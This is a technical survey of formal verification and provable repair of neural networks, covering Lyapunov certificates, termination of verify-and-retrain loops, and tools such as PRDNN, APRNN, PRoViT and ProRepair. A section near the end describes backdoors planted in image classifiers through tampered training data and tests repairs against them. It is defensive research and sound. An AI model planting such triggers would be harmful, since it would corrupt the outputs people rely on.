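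A Lyapunov function is a certificate that a system settles at a resting point. It is zero there, positive everywhere else, and always decreasing as the system moves. Abate and colleagues use the loop to train networks that are Lyapunov functions for fixed systems. One of their examples has two variables that change at the rates

x′ = −x + xy and y′ = −y

The goal was to prove that the system settles at (0, 0) from any starting point within a distance of 100. The network has two hidden units, each of which squares the weighted sum of its inputs, so it can represent functions such as V = x² + cy². The rate of change of this V is 2x²(y − 1) − 2cy², which must be negative everywhere except at (0, 0).

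With c = 1, V rises at a rate of 192 at the point (10, 2), so that point is a counterexample. Correcting it requires c > 25. If training picks c = 30, the verifier can return the counterexample (90, 2), which requires c > 2,025. If training then picks c = 2,500, the condition holds everywhere in the circle. The run that Abate and colleagues describe also took three rounds and two counterexamples.

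This example also shows that the worst violation isn't always the most useful counterexample. With c = 1, the worst violation is near (82, 58), but it rules out only values of c up to about 113.

For this system and distance, Abate and colleagues took between 2 and 120 seconds to find certificates with one hidden layer of 2 to 200 units. Four of their five two-layer networks timed out, and all five did at a distance of 200.

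In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) train the controller and the certificate together. Their controller steers a small spacecraft towards another one, under a speed limit that gets stricter as they approach. Before formal training, one network with two layers of 32 units docked in all 4,000 simulated runs but obeyed the speed limit in only 5% of them.

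For the loop, they chose a controller with two layers of 20 units and a certificate with two layers of 30. The certificate V has to meet three conditions:

- V is at most 1 at every starting state.
- V is above 1 at every unsafe state.
- Whenever V is at most 1 and the spacecraft has not docked, V falls by at least 10⁻⁷ at the next step.

V has a lower limit and can't fall forever, so the spacecraft must dock eventually. It can't enter an unsafe state on the way, because V would have to rise above 1.

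Training this certificate directly produced only one proof in 25 runs of up to 12 hours each, for the smallest of five starting areas. Mandal and colleagues then fixed the value of V in advance at unsafe and docked states, so that the network didn't have to learn it there. With this change, all five runs succeeded for starting positions within 2 metres in each direction, and two of five succeeded within 3 metres. At 4 metres, every run still timed out.

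Their solution was to divide the journey into stages. One controller handles the area near the target, and the next only has to get the spacecraft into that area. Five stages covered starting positions up to 11 metres away in each direction, and no reported stage needed more than ten rounds. The fastest total time, 5.7 hours, sums only the quickest of five runs at each stage. Dividing the problem clearly helped far more than running the original loop for longer, though even the largest starting area is small and the networks have only 100 hidden units per stage.

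### Signs that the loop is failing

**Retraining can make a network worse on old counterexamples.** Dreossi and colleagues kept half of each round's counterexamples for testing. On those from the first round, the original detector had a precision of 69.6%. The best detector reached 82.0% after the first round of retraining and 86.5% after the second, but only 83.8% after the third. Other third-round detectors, trained with different numbers of new counterexamples, had only 71% to 75%. Retesting on every old counterexample reveals such declines. Penalty training does this automatically, because it continues until the network is right on the whole list.

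**Later rounds can take longer.** Dreossi and colleagues needed about 6 hours to find enough counterexamples in the first round, 14 in the second and 26 in the third. They stopped the fourth after more than 50 hours. They see the increase as informal evidence that the detector was improving, which is reasonable, since failures had become harder to find. But the remaining failures were no milder, as precision on newly found counterexamples fell from 70% for the original detector to 59% after the first retraining and 53% after the second.

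Training can also take up most of the loop's running time. Zavatteri and colleagues start each round with new random weights and train on a growing dataset. Their longest run took 136 rounds and more than 14 hours, over 99% of it spent on training. The loop added about 118,000 examples to an original training set of 8,840.

**Accuracy can fall.** In that run, the property required mopping near a person to score no higher than mopping near an animal, and the error on test data rose from 0.060 to 0.161. Other runs with the same property took as few as two rounds and raised the error only to 0.066, so different training settings may be worth trying before giving up on a property.

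The networks repaired by SpecRepair agreed with the original ACAS Xu networks on a median of 99.5% of inputs, but one agreed on only 14.5%. Its scores had changed by 0.15 on average, so checking only the average change in scores would not have revealed the problem. Boetius and colleagues later repaired the same network with the early-exit verifier and kept 99.5% agreement.

**The verifier or the training step can get stuck.** When repairs failed in the experiments of Boetius and colleagues, either time ran out or training could not correct all the collected counterexamples. They saw no sign of the loop producing new counterexamples indefinitely. If training gets stuck, a different set of counterexamples sometimes helps. If the verifier times out, the network may already satisfy the property, and more time for the proof may help more than changing the weights again.

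## When the loop is guaranteed to stop

The verify-and-retrain loop ended with a proof in many experiments, but in principle it could keep finding new counterexamples for ever. Boetius and colleagues studied when the number of rounds is finite, assuming that both steps of every round succeed. This means that the verifier always finishes, and that each removal finds weights that make the network correct on every counterexample so far and locally minimise J, the quantity that the repair should keep small. (At a local minimum, no small change to the weights lowers J without breaking a constraint.)

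If the loop stops, the final weights are also a local minimum of J for the full repair problem, for the same reason that a global minimum would be the best possible repair.

### Worst and arbitrary counterexamples

Boetius and colleagues give an example with one weight θ and one input x between 0 and 1. The output, θ − x, must never be negative, and J is |θ|. The best repair is θ = 1, but the loop starts at θ = 0, where J is smallest.

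An optimal verifier returns the worst violation, x = 1, where the output is −1. Correcting it requires θ ≥ 1, so the removal step sets θ = 1. The output is then 1 − x, which is never negative on the interval, so the loop stops after one removal.

An early-exit verifier may return any x above θ. Suppose its Nth counterexample is 1/2 − 1/(N + 2), which gives 1/6, 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on. Each removal sets θ equal to the latest counterexample, because a larger value would raise J. The next number in the sequence is larger, so it is also a counterexample, and the loop never stops. θ approaches 1/2 without reaching it, so the output at x = 1 stays below −1/2 and the network doesn't approach a correct repair.

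The same problem had come up in semi-infinite programming, which studies optimisation problems like repair that have finitely many variables and infinitely many constraints. A lemma published in 2011 claimed that adding any violated constraint in each round was enough for convergence. *A note on semi-infinite program bounding methods* (Harwood, Papageorgiou and Trespalacios, 2019) disproved it with an example much like θ − x.

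They also proved a corrected version, which assumes that the variables and the constraint indices (here, the weights and inputs) lie in closed, bounded sets and that each removal finds a global minimum. If every counterexample is also at least some fixed fraction as bad as the worst one, the lowest J found in each round converges to the true optimum.

If that fraction is one half, the verifier in the θ − x example may return 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on. θ now approaches the correct value of 1, but the loop still never stops.

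### Linear models and single neurons

Boetius and colleagues proved that the loop stops for linear models if the verifier is optimal. The margin must be linear in the input, and the input set must be a closed polytope, such as a box, but J can be any function. The proof covers linear regression, linear support vector machines and networks without non-linear units.

The proof relies on the corners of the input set:

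1. A linear function on a polytope takes its lowest value at a corner, so the worst violation is always at a corner.
2. A polytope has finitely many corners. If the loop continues for long enough, the verifier must return a corner that is already on the list.
3. The current weights are right on everything on the list, so the margin at that corner is at least zero.
4. This corner has the smallest margin in the whole set, so the property holds and the loop stops.

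The number of removals is therefore at most the number of corners. A box with five inputs has 32 corners, but a box around a CIFAR-10 image has 2³⁰⁷², so the guarantee is of little use for estimating running time on image models.

A similar proof works for a single ReLU or sigmoid unit when the input set is a box. The margin must be continuous and monotone in each input when the others are fixed, but it need not be linear. From any worst input, we can move one coordinate at a time to a side of the box without raising the margin, until we reach a corner that is at least as bad.

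For example, suppose the unit ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂ − 0.2) must output at most 0.5 when x₁ is between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ is between 0.1 and 0.3. The output never decreases as x₁ increases or increases as x₂ increases, so its maximum is 0.7, at the corner (0.6, 0.1). Retraining may change the signs of the weights and move the maximum to another corner, but the input region has only four corners.

### Unbounded input sets

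If the input set is unbounded, the loop can run for ever even with an optimal verifier. Boetius and colleagues prove this with a network whose satisfaction function reduces to

m(θ, x) = ReLU(θ − x) + ReLU(−θ) − 1

The value m must be at least zero for every real x, and J is ReLU(−θ). J is zero for every θ ≥ 0, so the loop can start at θ = 0. The worst inputs are then all x ≥ 0, where m = −1. If the verifier returns x = 0, keeping J at zero requires θ ≥ 1. If the removal step then picks θ = 1, the verifier can return x = 1, which requires θ ≥ 2, and the loop can continue this way forever.

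A correct repair exists at θ = −1, where m is never negative and J is only 1. The loop moves further from this solution in every round because each list of counterexamples still allows a positive θ with J = 0.

Gradient-based training would fail differently here. When x is above θ, a small change to θ leaves m at −1, so the gradient is zero and gives no direction for removing the counterexample.

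Limiting the weights would solve the problem. If θ must stay between −10 and 10, the loop can run only until θ = 10 and the verifier returns x = 10. Correcting this with a positive weight would require θ ≥ 11, so the removal step must choose θ = −1, and the loop stops. Convergence proofs in semi-infinite programming usually assume bounded sets for similar reasons, and *Adaptive discretization-based algorithms for semi-infinite programs with unbounded variables* confirms that convergence can fail without them.

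### Full networks on bounded input sets

Local robustness and the ACAS Xu properties have bounded input sets, so this case matters most in practice. Boetius and colleagues could neither prove nor disprove that the loop always stops with an optimal verifier for such properties. The argument about corners doesn't work for full networks, because the worst input can lie anywhere in the set and can move when the weights change.

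Later papers still treat the loop as not guaranteed to stop. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) repeats that it need not terminate in general. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, write that repair by fine-tuning loses any guarantee of termination or progress.

In fact, a small example shows that bounded inputs and an optimal verifier are not enough. Take the network

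net(x) = |x − θ| + θ − 1/2

with x between 0 and 1 and θ starting at 0, and require that the output never be negative. Five ReLU units can compute this. Two units in the first layer output θ and x. Three in the second layer compute ReLU(x − θ), ReLU(θ − x) and ReLU(θ), and the output adds these and subtracts 1/2.

The worst input is x = θ, where the first term is zero. If the latest counterexample is c, the output at c is 2θ − c − 1/2 for θ above c, so correcting it requires moving θ at least halfway from c to 1/2. If each removal makes the smallest possible change, θ goes from 0 to 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on, halving its distance from 1/2 in every round without ever reaching it.

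The loop can behave this way even if it can change every weight. Let J be the sum of the absolute changes to all the weights and biases. At the latest counterexample, a small increase in θ raises the output by twice that amount, while an equally small change to any other weight or bias raises it by at most about the size of the change. Changing θ alone therefore gives a local minimum of J, and the loop requires only a local minimum.

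This network is artificial, so we can't infer from it how often real repairs behave like this. The failure is also milder than with an unbounded input set, because θ converges to a value that satisfies the property.

### Why a margin makes the loop stop

In both bounded examples, each removal barely corrects the latest counterexample, so the next one can be very close to it. We can prevent this by requiring a margin of at least ε > 0 at every counterexample on the list, while the verifier still checks only for a margin of zero.

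In the θ − x example with ε = 0.1, a counterexample is an x above the current θ, and the next θ must be at least x + 0.1, so each removal raises θ by more than 0.1. After ten removals, θ is above 1 and no counterexamples are left, regardless of which ones the verifier returned.

Suppose an early-exit verifier always returns the first number in the sequence 1/6, 1/4, 3/10, … that is still a counterexample:

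| Removal | Counterexample | New θ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 ≈ 0.167 | 0.267 |
| 2 | 3/10 = 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 9/22 ≈ 0.409 | 0.509 |

No number in the sequence reaches 1/2, so the verifier must now return a larger counterexample or prove the property. In the |x − θ| example, a margin of 0.01 is enough for the loop to stop after six removals if only θ changes.

The argument extends to any network that is continuous in its weights and inputs, including ReLU networks, if both lie in closed, bounded sets and the margin is a continuous function of the output:

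1. A continuous function on a closed, bounded set is uniformly continuous. There is therefore a distance δ such that moving the weights by less than δ changes the margin by less than ε at every input.
2. Suppose the weights in round k have a counterexample xₖ, so their margin there is below zero.
3. In all later rounds, the weights have a margin of at least ε at xₖ, because xₖ stays on the list.
4. The margin at xₖ has changed by more than ε, so the weights in round k are at least δ away from those in every later round.
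5. A closed, bounded set has room for only finitely many points that are all at least δ apart, so the loop must stop.

The argument requires every removal to succeed on the whole list of counterexamples. If the loop dropped old counterexamples, it could return to earlier weights and repeat the same rounds. The argument doesn't require finding the worst counterexample or reaching the lowest J.

This may help explain why early-exit verifiers worked well in the experiments of Boetius and colleagues despite the theoretical problem. Training moves in finite steps and rarely stops exactly where the margin is zero, so it probably often leaves a small positive margin by accident. Boetius and colleagues did not establish why these verifiers worked well.

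### A bound on the number of rounds

In *Cutting-Set Methods for Robust Convex Optimization with Pessimizing Oracles*, Mutapcic and Boyd (2008) use the same idea to bound the number of rounds. Their loop has no margin and stops when the worst violation is at most a chosen tolerance. We can apply their calculation to a margin of ε.

Suppose the n weights always lie within a distance R of some central point, and moving them by a distance d changes the margin at any input by at most G·d. The weights in any two rounds are then more than ε/G apart. If we draw a ball of radius ε/(2G) around each set of weights, the balls don't overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius R + ε/(2G). Comparing volumes gives

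number of rounds ≤ (2RG/ε + 1)ⁿ

(The formula in the paper lacks the factor of 2, because the calculation uses the diameter of the small balls as their radius.)

In the θ − x example, θ stays between 0 and 1.1, so R = 0.55. With G = 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 12 rounds. The direct argument gives 11 rounds, including the final check that proves the property.

The bound is useless for a real network. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, so even if 2RG/ε were only 1, the bound would be 2¹³⁰⁰⁰, a number with more than 3,900 digits. Actual runs can be far shorter. Mutapcic and Boyd chose weights for 40 antennas whose exact positions were uncertain, and their loop reached a tolerance of 0.0001 in 20 rounds. Their optimisation step was a convex problem, which a solver can handle reliably. The proof doesn't need convexity, but without it the removal step may be very hard.

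### What a margin costs

A margin can make the repair worse than necessary. In the θ − x example, the final θ can be as high as 1.1, although 1 would be enough. *Approximate solutions of convex semi-infinite optimization problems in finitely many iterations* (Schmid and Poursanidis, 2021) shows that the gap to the best solution shrinks to zero as the margin does, if the constraints are convex in the variables and some solution satisfies them all with room to spare. Repeating the loop with smaller and smaller margins then gets as close to the best solution as desired in finitely many rounds.

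Network constraints are generally not convex in the weights, and requiring even a tiny margin can then greatly increase the minimum of the objective J. Schmid and Poursanidis give an example with one variable θ between −2 and 2. In the notation used here, the margin is 1 − θ² when θ is between −1 and 1, and zero elsewhere. Every θ satisfies the property, but only values strictly between −1 and 1 have a positive margin. If J = 100·(2 − θ), the minimum is J = 0, at θ = 2. Requiring any positive margin forces θ below 1 and J above 100.

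ReLU networks can easily have margins of exactly zero. If the last layer is a ReLU and the property requires a non-positive output, the best possible margin is zero, so requiring a positive margin would make a satisfiable property impossible to satisfy. We can avoid this by measuring the margin on the ReLU's input, which can be negative.

Semi-infinite programming also has methods that limit the loss without requiring convexity. *A Feasible Point Adaptation of the Blankenship and Falk Algorithm* (2011) modifies a 1976 version of the loop. It sets a target for J and either finds a solution that meets it or proves that none exists. Repeating this with different targets narrows down the best achievable J. *A Hybrid Discretization Algorithm with Guaranteed Feasibility* combines this approach with a margin and, under mild assumptions, finds a nearly optimal solution in finitely many rounds. Both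 methods are designed to find global solutions, whereas retraining a network generally finds only a local one.

### When a removal fails

All these guarantees assume that every removal succeeds, but there may be no weights that give the correct output for every counterexample on the list. If no weights in the allowed set satisfy the property, the loop can't end with a proof. With a margin, it can complete only finitely many removals, so one must eventually fail. If a complete solver fails, no repair with the required margin exists, but gradient descent can fail even when such a repair exists.

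Deciding whether a repair exists may be harder than verification. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) considers repairs that change at most k weights. If the new weights must come from a finite grid, the problem is in the class Σ₂ᵖ. This class covers questions of whether some choice withstands every possible challenge, here whether some set of weights gives the right output on every input. The search for a counterexample to a fixed network is in NP, where the question is only whether a suitable choice exists. If the weights can be any real numbers that meet given linear constraints, the paper places the problem in ∃∀ℝ, the corresponding class for real numbers. These are upper limits on the difficulty, and the paper only conjectures that they are tight.

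Computers store each weight in a fixed number of bits rather than as an arbitrary real number, so a network has only finitely many possible settings. Each counterexample on the list permanently rules out every setting that fails on it. If every removal succeeds exactly, the loop must therefore stop even without a margin. But 13,000 weights of 32 bits each have 2⁴¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, so this guarantee is no more useful in practice than the bound from the margin argument. A repair tool that searches over real numbers and rounds afterwards also needs to verify the rounded network, because rounding can undo the repair.

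Kresse and colleagues avoid retraining by using controllers with a simpler structure, which divide a system's possible states into finitely many cells and assign one action to each. Their procedure, ReachECO, computes which states the system could reach and checks whether any might be unsafe. If so, it searches for different actions at the step where this happens. If none is safe, it goes back one step at a time, because a car, for example, may already be going too fast to brake before it reaches an obstacle. Each repair changes the action only in selected cells.

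ReachECO provably always stops, and it repaired controllers on three benchmarks, including a docking task. However, it can return "unknown" if it finds no safe sequence of actions. A safe repair may still exist in that case, because ReachECO overestimates the set of reachable states.

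## Repairing chosen inputs by solving for new weights

Linear programming can correct a list of counterexamples more reliably than gradient descent if we change the weights of only one layer and keep the on/off state of every later unit fixed. The output is then linear in the unknown weights, so we can find them by solving a linear program, which minimises a linear quantity under linear constraints. Standard solvers find the best solution or prove that none exists.

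### A worked example

The last layer is the simplest to repair because no units come after it. Suppose a network labels an image B when the correct label is A. The last layer receives the values (1, 2) and multiplies them by each class's weights. Class A has weights (1, 0) and class B has weights (0, 1), so A scores 1 and B scores 2.

The earlier layers don't change, so the values 1 and 2 are constants. If we want A to lead by at least 0.1, the new weights must satisfy

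(a₁ + 2a₂) − (b₁ + 2b₂) ≥ 0.1

A's lead has to rise by 1.1, from −1 to 0.1. The smallest change, measured by the sum of squares, adds t·(1, 2) to A's weights and subtracts the same from B's. This raises A's score by 5t and lowers B's by 5t, so 10t = 1.1 and t = 0.11. The new weights are A = (1.11, 0.22) and B = (−0.11, 0.78), and the scores are 1.55 and 1.45.

Another image, with last-layer inputs (1, 1.2), scored 1 for A and 1.2 for B before the repair. After the repair it scores 1.37 for A and 0.83 for B, so its label flips from B to A. If B was correct, the repair has caused a new error, an example of drawdown.

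The original network chose A when the second value was smaller than the first. The repaired network chooses A when the second value is less than about 2.18 times the first, so every image in between changes from B to A. This corrects the images that show A but misclassifies those that show B. The same change therefore causes both generalisation and drawdown, and which one dominates depends on the images in that range.

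We could protect the second image by requiring B to keep a lead of 0.1 there. The smallest change is then A = (0.3, 0.625) and B = (0.7, 0.375), which gives both images the right label. But an image with values (1, 0), which the original network labelled A by a wide margin, now gets the label B. If we add a constraint to protect that image too, the program has no solution, because the three images lie on a straight line and A's lead changes linearly along it, so A can't lead at both ends and trail in the middle.

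Minimising a sum of squares makes this a quadratic program rather than a linear one. Repair tools usually minimise the sum of the absolute changes or the largest single change, which a linear program can do with a few extra variables. In the example, raising one weight of A from 0 to 0.55 gives the smallest sum, and changing all four weights by 0.18 gives the smallest maximum. Both repairs also flip the classification of the image at (1, 1.2).

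### PRDNN: separate channels for activations and values

Repairing an earlier layer is harder because new weights can switch later units on or off, and the linear formula no longer holds when that happens. Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this with PRDNN, which keeps two copies of the network. The activation channel keeps the original weights and determines which units are on. The value channel computes the output using those on/off states, and the repair changes only the value channel's weights.

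Their one-input network from the first section shows why this is necessary. For positive x it outputs max(0, qx − 1) − max(0, px), with p = q = 1. Suppose the output at x = 0.5, currently −0.5, must be between −1 and −0.8, and the output at x = 1.5, currently −1, must be between −0.2 and 0. With the original on/off states, the outputs are −0.5p and 1.5q − 1 − 1.5p, and the smallest total change that satisfies both requirements is to p = 1.6 and q = 2.133, which gives −0.8 and −0.2.

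These weights would fail in an ordinary network because at x = 0.5 the sum 2.133x − 1 is now slightly positive, so its unit switches on and raises the output to −0.73. In PRDNN, the activation channel keeps that unit off until x = 1. The disadvantage is that the output can jump at the border between linear regions, here from −1.6 to −0.47 at x = 1.

PRDNN works as follows:

1. Copy the original weights into both channels and choose a layer of the value channel to repair.
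2. For each listed input, compute how much each output changes per unit change in each weight of that layer.
3. Write every requirement on the outputs as a linear inequality in the weight changes.
4. Solve for the smallest change that satisfies all of them.
5. Add the change to the value channel, or report that no change to this layer can work.

The program has one unknown per weight in the layer and one constraint per comparison between scores, and solvers run in polynomial time. Point repair works with curved activation functions such as tanh as well as with ReLUs, because the value channel uses the tangent to the curve at the point the activation channel computed.

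Sotoudeh and Thakur used PRDNN to repair SqueezeNet on up to 752 photographs that commonly fool image classifiers. With all 752, PRDNN found repairs in seven of the ten layers it tried, proved that no repair existed in two, and timed out on one. The best of these repairs lowered accuracy on about 500 ordinary photographs by 5.3 percentage points. Fine-tuning all layers until the network classified every photograph in the repair set correctly lowered it by 13.4 or 15.4 points, depending on the settings.

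This comparison somewhat favours PRDNN, because the researchers picked the best layer by its accuracy on those same ordinary photographs. Repairing that layer took eight and a half minutes, but trying all ten layers in turn took over four hours, compared with 1.4 and 2.6 hours for the two fine-tuning runs. In a test with 400 photographs, repairing early layers could reduce accuracy far more than repairing late ones.

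### APRNN: keeping the original architecture

A network repaired with PRDNN needs special software to run its two channels. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) introduces APRNN, which returns an ordinary network with the same structure as the original. APRNN's linear program has added constraints that hold each unit in a chosen state at every listed input, so the linear formula remains correct after the repair.

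In the one-input example, the unit max(0, qx − 1) must stay off at x = 0.5 and on at x = 1.5. If its constant can change as well as the weights, the smallest change that works gives p = 1.6, q = 2.2 and a constant of −1.1. The unit then switches on at exactly x = 0.5, and an ordinary network with these weights outputs −0.8 and −0.2 as required. The total change is 1.9, larger than PRDNN's 1.73 because the extra constraints rule out the smaller change.

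APRNN can also adjust the biases of all later layers. A bias is only added to a sum, so this never multiplies two unknowns.

The constraints on unit states can rule out valid repairs. Tao and colleagues give an example with three inputs, 2.5, 3 and 3.5, whose outputs must be at most 0.4, at least 0.5 and at most 0.5, respectively. All three inputs lie in the same linear region, so the middle output is the average of the other two and cannot exceed 0.45. PRDNN cannot solve this because it never moves inputs between regions. APRNN can, if the user tells it to give the first input the on/off states that the network has at 1.5. A failure of APRNN therefore shows only that no repair exists with the chosen states.

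Tao and colleagues compared the two tools by using each to repair handwritten-digit classifiers on 100 foggy digits. They measured generalisation as the gain in accuracy on 9,000 other foggy digits, of which the original networks classified fewer than 20% correctly. "9 × 200" means nine layers with 200 units in each hidden layer.

| Network | Tool | Accuracy lost on clear digits | Gain on other foggy digits | Time |
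|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 100 | PRDNN | 2.1 points | 23.3 points | 187 s |
| 3 × 100 | APRNN | 1.3 points | 31.5 points | 5 s |
| 9 × 100 | PRDNN | 9.6 points | 9.2 points | 11 s |
| 9 × 100 | APRNN | 2.7 points | 19.1 points | 92 s |
| 9 × 200 | PRDNN | 3.9 points | 6.6 points | 15 s |
| 9 × 200 | APRNN | 1.4 points | 24.7 points | 372 s |

APRNN did better on both accuracy measures for every network, though it was slower on the two deeper ones. Even after its best repair, the network misclassified about half of the other foggy digits.

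APRNN also repaired two much larger ImageNet classifiers, ResNet152 (60 million parameters) and VGG19 (144 million), on 50 misclassified photographs at a time. PRDNN ran out of memory on both. Each APRNN repair took between 32 and 61 minutes and lowered ordinary accuracy by at most 1.3 points.

### PRoViT: repairing the last layer of vision transformers

Vision transformers have layers that multiply computed values together, so fixing on/off states doesn't make these layers linear. The last layer is still linear, and *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*, by Nawas, Tao and Thakur, presents PRoViT, a tool that repairs only that layer.

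The main difficulty is the size of the program. The transformer ViT-B/16 passes 768 values to its last layer and chooses among 1,000 classes, so that layer has 769,000 unknown weights and biases. Each image needs 999 comparisons, so 700 images need about 700,000. The solver took almost eight hours on a program of this size and ran out of memory when the researchers added more images.

PRoViT changes only the weights and biases of classes that appear on the list. The scores of all other classes stay the same, so one constraint per image can replace most of the comparisons. It requires the correct score to exceed the highest score that the original network gave. The 700 images came from 14 classes, which leaves 10,766 unknowns and 9,800 constraints. This program took 261 seconds, and drawdown and generalisation were almost the same as with the full program.

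The researchers then used larger lists of photographs altered by fog, frost, snow or brightness. The lists had 500 images per class, made from five photographs at different severities and rotations. The researchers measured generalisation on images made from 45 other photographs of each class. The table shows results for the transformer ViT-L/32, which had 77.0% ordinary accuracy before repair. Both methods corrected every listed image.

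| List | Method | Ordinary accuracy lost | Gain on similar images | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 images, 4 classes | Linear program | 0.01 points | 43.8 points | 7 min |
| 2,000 images, 4 classes | Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.22 points | 53.4 points | 9 min |
| 10,000 images, 20 classes | Linear program | 0.02 points | 31.7 points | 52 min |
| 10,000 images, 20 classes | Fine-tuning the last layer | 3.24 points | 36.2 points | 66 min |

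Fine-tuning every layer on the 2,000 images reduced the network's score from 77.0 points to 0.2. The network had probably learned to give almost every image one of the four listed labels.

The fine-tuned networks in the table have the same guarantee on the list as those from the linear program, because anybody can check a finite list by running the network on it. The linear program's advantages are that it keeps the change small, doesn't depend on a learning rate, and can prove when its constraints have no solution. But it can be far slower. For 2,000 images from 400 classes, it took 42 hours, while fine-tuning the last layer took 53 seconds. Fine-tuning also gained more on similar images (11.5 points against 5.4) but lost more ordinary accuracy (5.7 points against 0.1). PRoViT can combine the two methods by fine-tuning briefly and then using the linear program to fix whatever is still wrong.

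Repairing only the last layer works less well on older architectures. With the 2,000-image list, the linear program reduced ordinary accuracy by 11.3 points on ResNet152 and by only 1.0 point on VGG19, but fine-tuning VGG19's last layer reduced it by 56 points. Nawas and colleagues have no theoretical explanation for the difference.

### ProRepair: giving the early layers a proved target

Ma and colleagues leave the last layers alone and change the early ones. The values that the early layers pass on are the image's features. ProRepair, their tool, first finds features that the later layers provably classify correctly, then trains the early layers to produce them:

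1. Draw a small box around the image's current features.
2. Compute linear lower bounds on the margins across the box, as a verifier would. If none is below zero, every point in the box provably gets the right label.
3. Otherwise, move the centre of the box to the corner that looks best according to the bounds that are still below zero, and go back to step 2.
4. Once every listed image has a proved box, train the early layers to bring each image's features towards the centre of its box. Stop when the network is right on the whole list.

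In the worked example, the features are (1, 2) and the margin is the first value minus the second. With a box radius of 0.1, the lowest margin in the first box is −1.2. Each move adds 0.1 to the first value and subtracts 0.1 from the second, which raises the lowest margin by 0.2. After six moves, the centre is at (1.6, 1.4) and the lowest margin is zero, so the box is proved. Training then has to move the image's features from (1, 2) to near (1.6, 1.4).

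The class weights stay at (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the network still labels an image with features (1, 1.2) as B as long as those features don't change. But training the early layers can change them, so drawdown remains possible.

Training moves the features toward the centre of the box because the distance to the box's nearest point shrinks to zero at the edge. The gradient of that distance would fade there too, so training could stall just outside. If the features come within one radius of the centre, they must be inside the box, and the label is right.

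ProRepair doesn't need a linear program or fixed on/off states, so it also works with smooth activation functions. Unlike PRDNN's single-layer repair, it doesn't guarantee the smallest possible change, and a failure doesn't prove that no repair exists.

### Results on backdoors

Ma and colleagues tested ProRepair on backdoors. An attacker plants a backdoor by tampering with the training data or the network, so that a chosen pattern (the trigger) makes the network give a wrong label. The tests covered 24 settings, combining two architectures, four image datasets and three attacks. The task for each method was to correct the network's labels for 50 misclassified images containing the trigger.

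The comparison included two methods without guarantees. SEAM makes a network forget and then relearn, and I-REPAIR fine-tunes the weights that seem responsible for the errors. Both also received clean images amounting to 1% of the training data. The table gives averages over the settings in which each method returned a network. Before repair, the networks correctly classified about 6% of images with the trigger.

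| Method | Settings with a result | Listed images right | Ordinary accuracy lost | Other triggered images right | Time per repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRepair | 24 | 100% | 1.9 points | 73% | 1–2 s |
| APRNN | 22 | 100% | 35 points | 16% | 2–29 min |
| PRDNN | 21 | 100% | 42 points | 18% | 15 min – 6.4 h |
| SEAM | 24 | 76% | 33 points | 35% | 0.4–7 s |
| I-REPAIR | 24 | 35% | 7 points | 20% | 1–25 s |

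PRDNN's three missing results are for ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, where it needed more than 256 GB of memory. With 100 classes, each image requires 99 comparisons, while CIFAR-10 requires only nine. In APRNN's two missing cases, the linear program had no solution.

Results varied widely around these averages. On a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, APRNN kept more ordinary accuracy than ProRepair under one attack (92.9% against 90.5%), but it corrected only 30% of the other triggered images, while ProRepair corrected 90%. On a VGG11 network for traffic signs, APRNN corrected all 50 listed images but reduced ordinary accuracy from 97.6% to 5.4%, so the guarantee for those 50 images was of little use.

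Ma and colleagues attribute such collapses to the earlier tools' changes to the last layers. These changes alter which features lead to which label for every image at once. This fits the worked example, where a single correction relabelled a whole range of images. However, ProRepair's developers ran this comparison, and drawdown depends heavily on the choice of layer, so PRDNN and APRNN might do better with other settings.

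ProRepair also worked against two other attacks, one with a different wrong label for each class and one with an almost invisible trigger. Across four more networks, it lowered ordinary accuracy by 2.3 points on average and corrected 60% to 87% of the other triggered images. Its weakest results were on CIFAR-100 with a trigger blended into the whole image, where it corrected only 29% and 33%, so an attacker who knows that trigger could still cause many errors.

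### Does point repair only memorise its list?

Correcting listed inputs may be no better than storing their labels. Tao and colleagues tested this with a lookup table that overrides the network's output on the 100 foggy digits. It took less than a second, lost no accuracy on clear digits and gained none on other foggy ones. REASSURE, a tool that adds a small patch network for each faulty linear region, had the same effect on accuracy but took between 8 minutes and 4 hours. Correcting the whole list, even without drawdown, is therefore no evidence that a repair has dealt with the underlying fault.

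The evidence on generalisation depends on the method. Ma and colleagues repaired a six-layer digit classifier on 100 images at a time for each of 15 sets in a collection of altered digits, then tested it on other images from the same set. PRDNN and APRNN each made the network slightly worse on these other images in eight of the 15 cases. ProRepair made it better in all 15. Here are the averages, with fog shown separately because it was the hardest case:

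| Method | Clear digits right | Other altered digits right | Other foggy digits right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 96.3% | 75.3% | 23.2% | – |
| PRDNN | 93.8% | 76.7% | 30.0% | 5 s |
| APRNN | 93.4% | 80.3% | 56.2% | 100 s |
| REASSURE | 96.3% | 75.4% | 23.2% | 32 min |
| ProRepair | 95.6% | 88.1% | 81.9% | 1.6 s |

Correcting 100 foggy digits with ProRepair raised accuracy on other foggy digits by almost 59 percentage points, so the repair did more than memorise the corrections. The proved box seems to contribute to this generalisation, which was worse in every test when Ma and colleagues replaced the box with a single set of target features found by gradient descent. Ordinary accuracy stayed high after the replacement.

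Longer lists can also help repairs generalise. In the backdoor tests, PRDNN and APRNN generalised better as the list grew from 10 to 100 images, but they ran out of memory or had no solution more often. Nawas and colleagues saw no gain on similar images after repairing ViT-B/16 on 100 images from two classes, but a gain of 10 points after repairing it on 200 images from four classes.

The size of a gain also depends on how similar the test images are to the list. APRNN raised accuracy by 19 points on ResNet152 and 23 on VGG19, but the test used the same 50 photographs with lighter or heavier fog. PRoViT's test is harder because it uses different photographs. Sotoudeh and Thakur could not measure generalisation in the SqueezeNet experiment, because its photographs have no common fault that a repair could correct.

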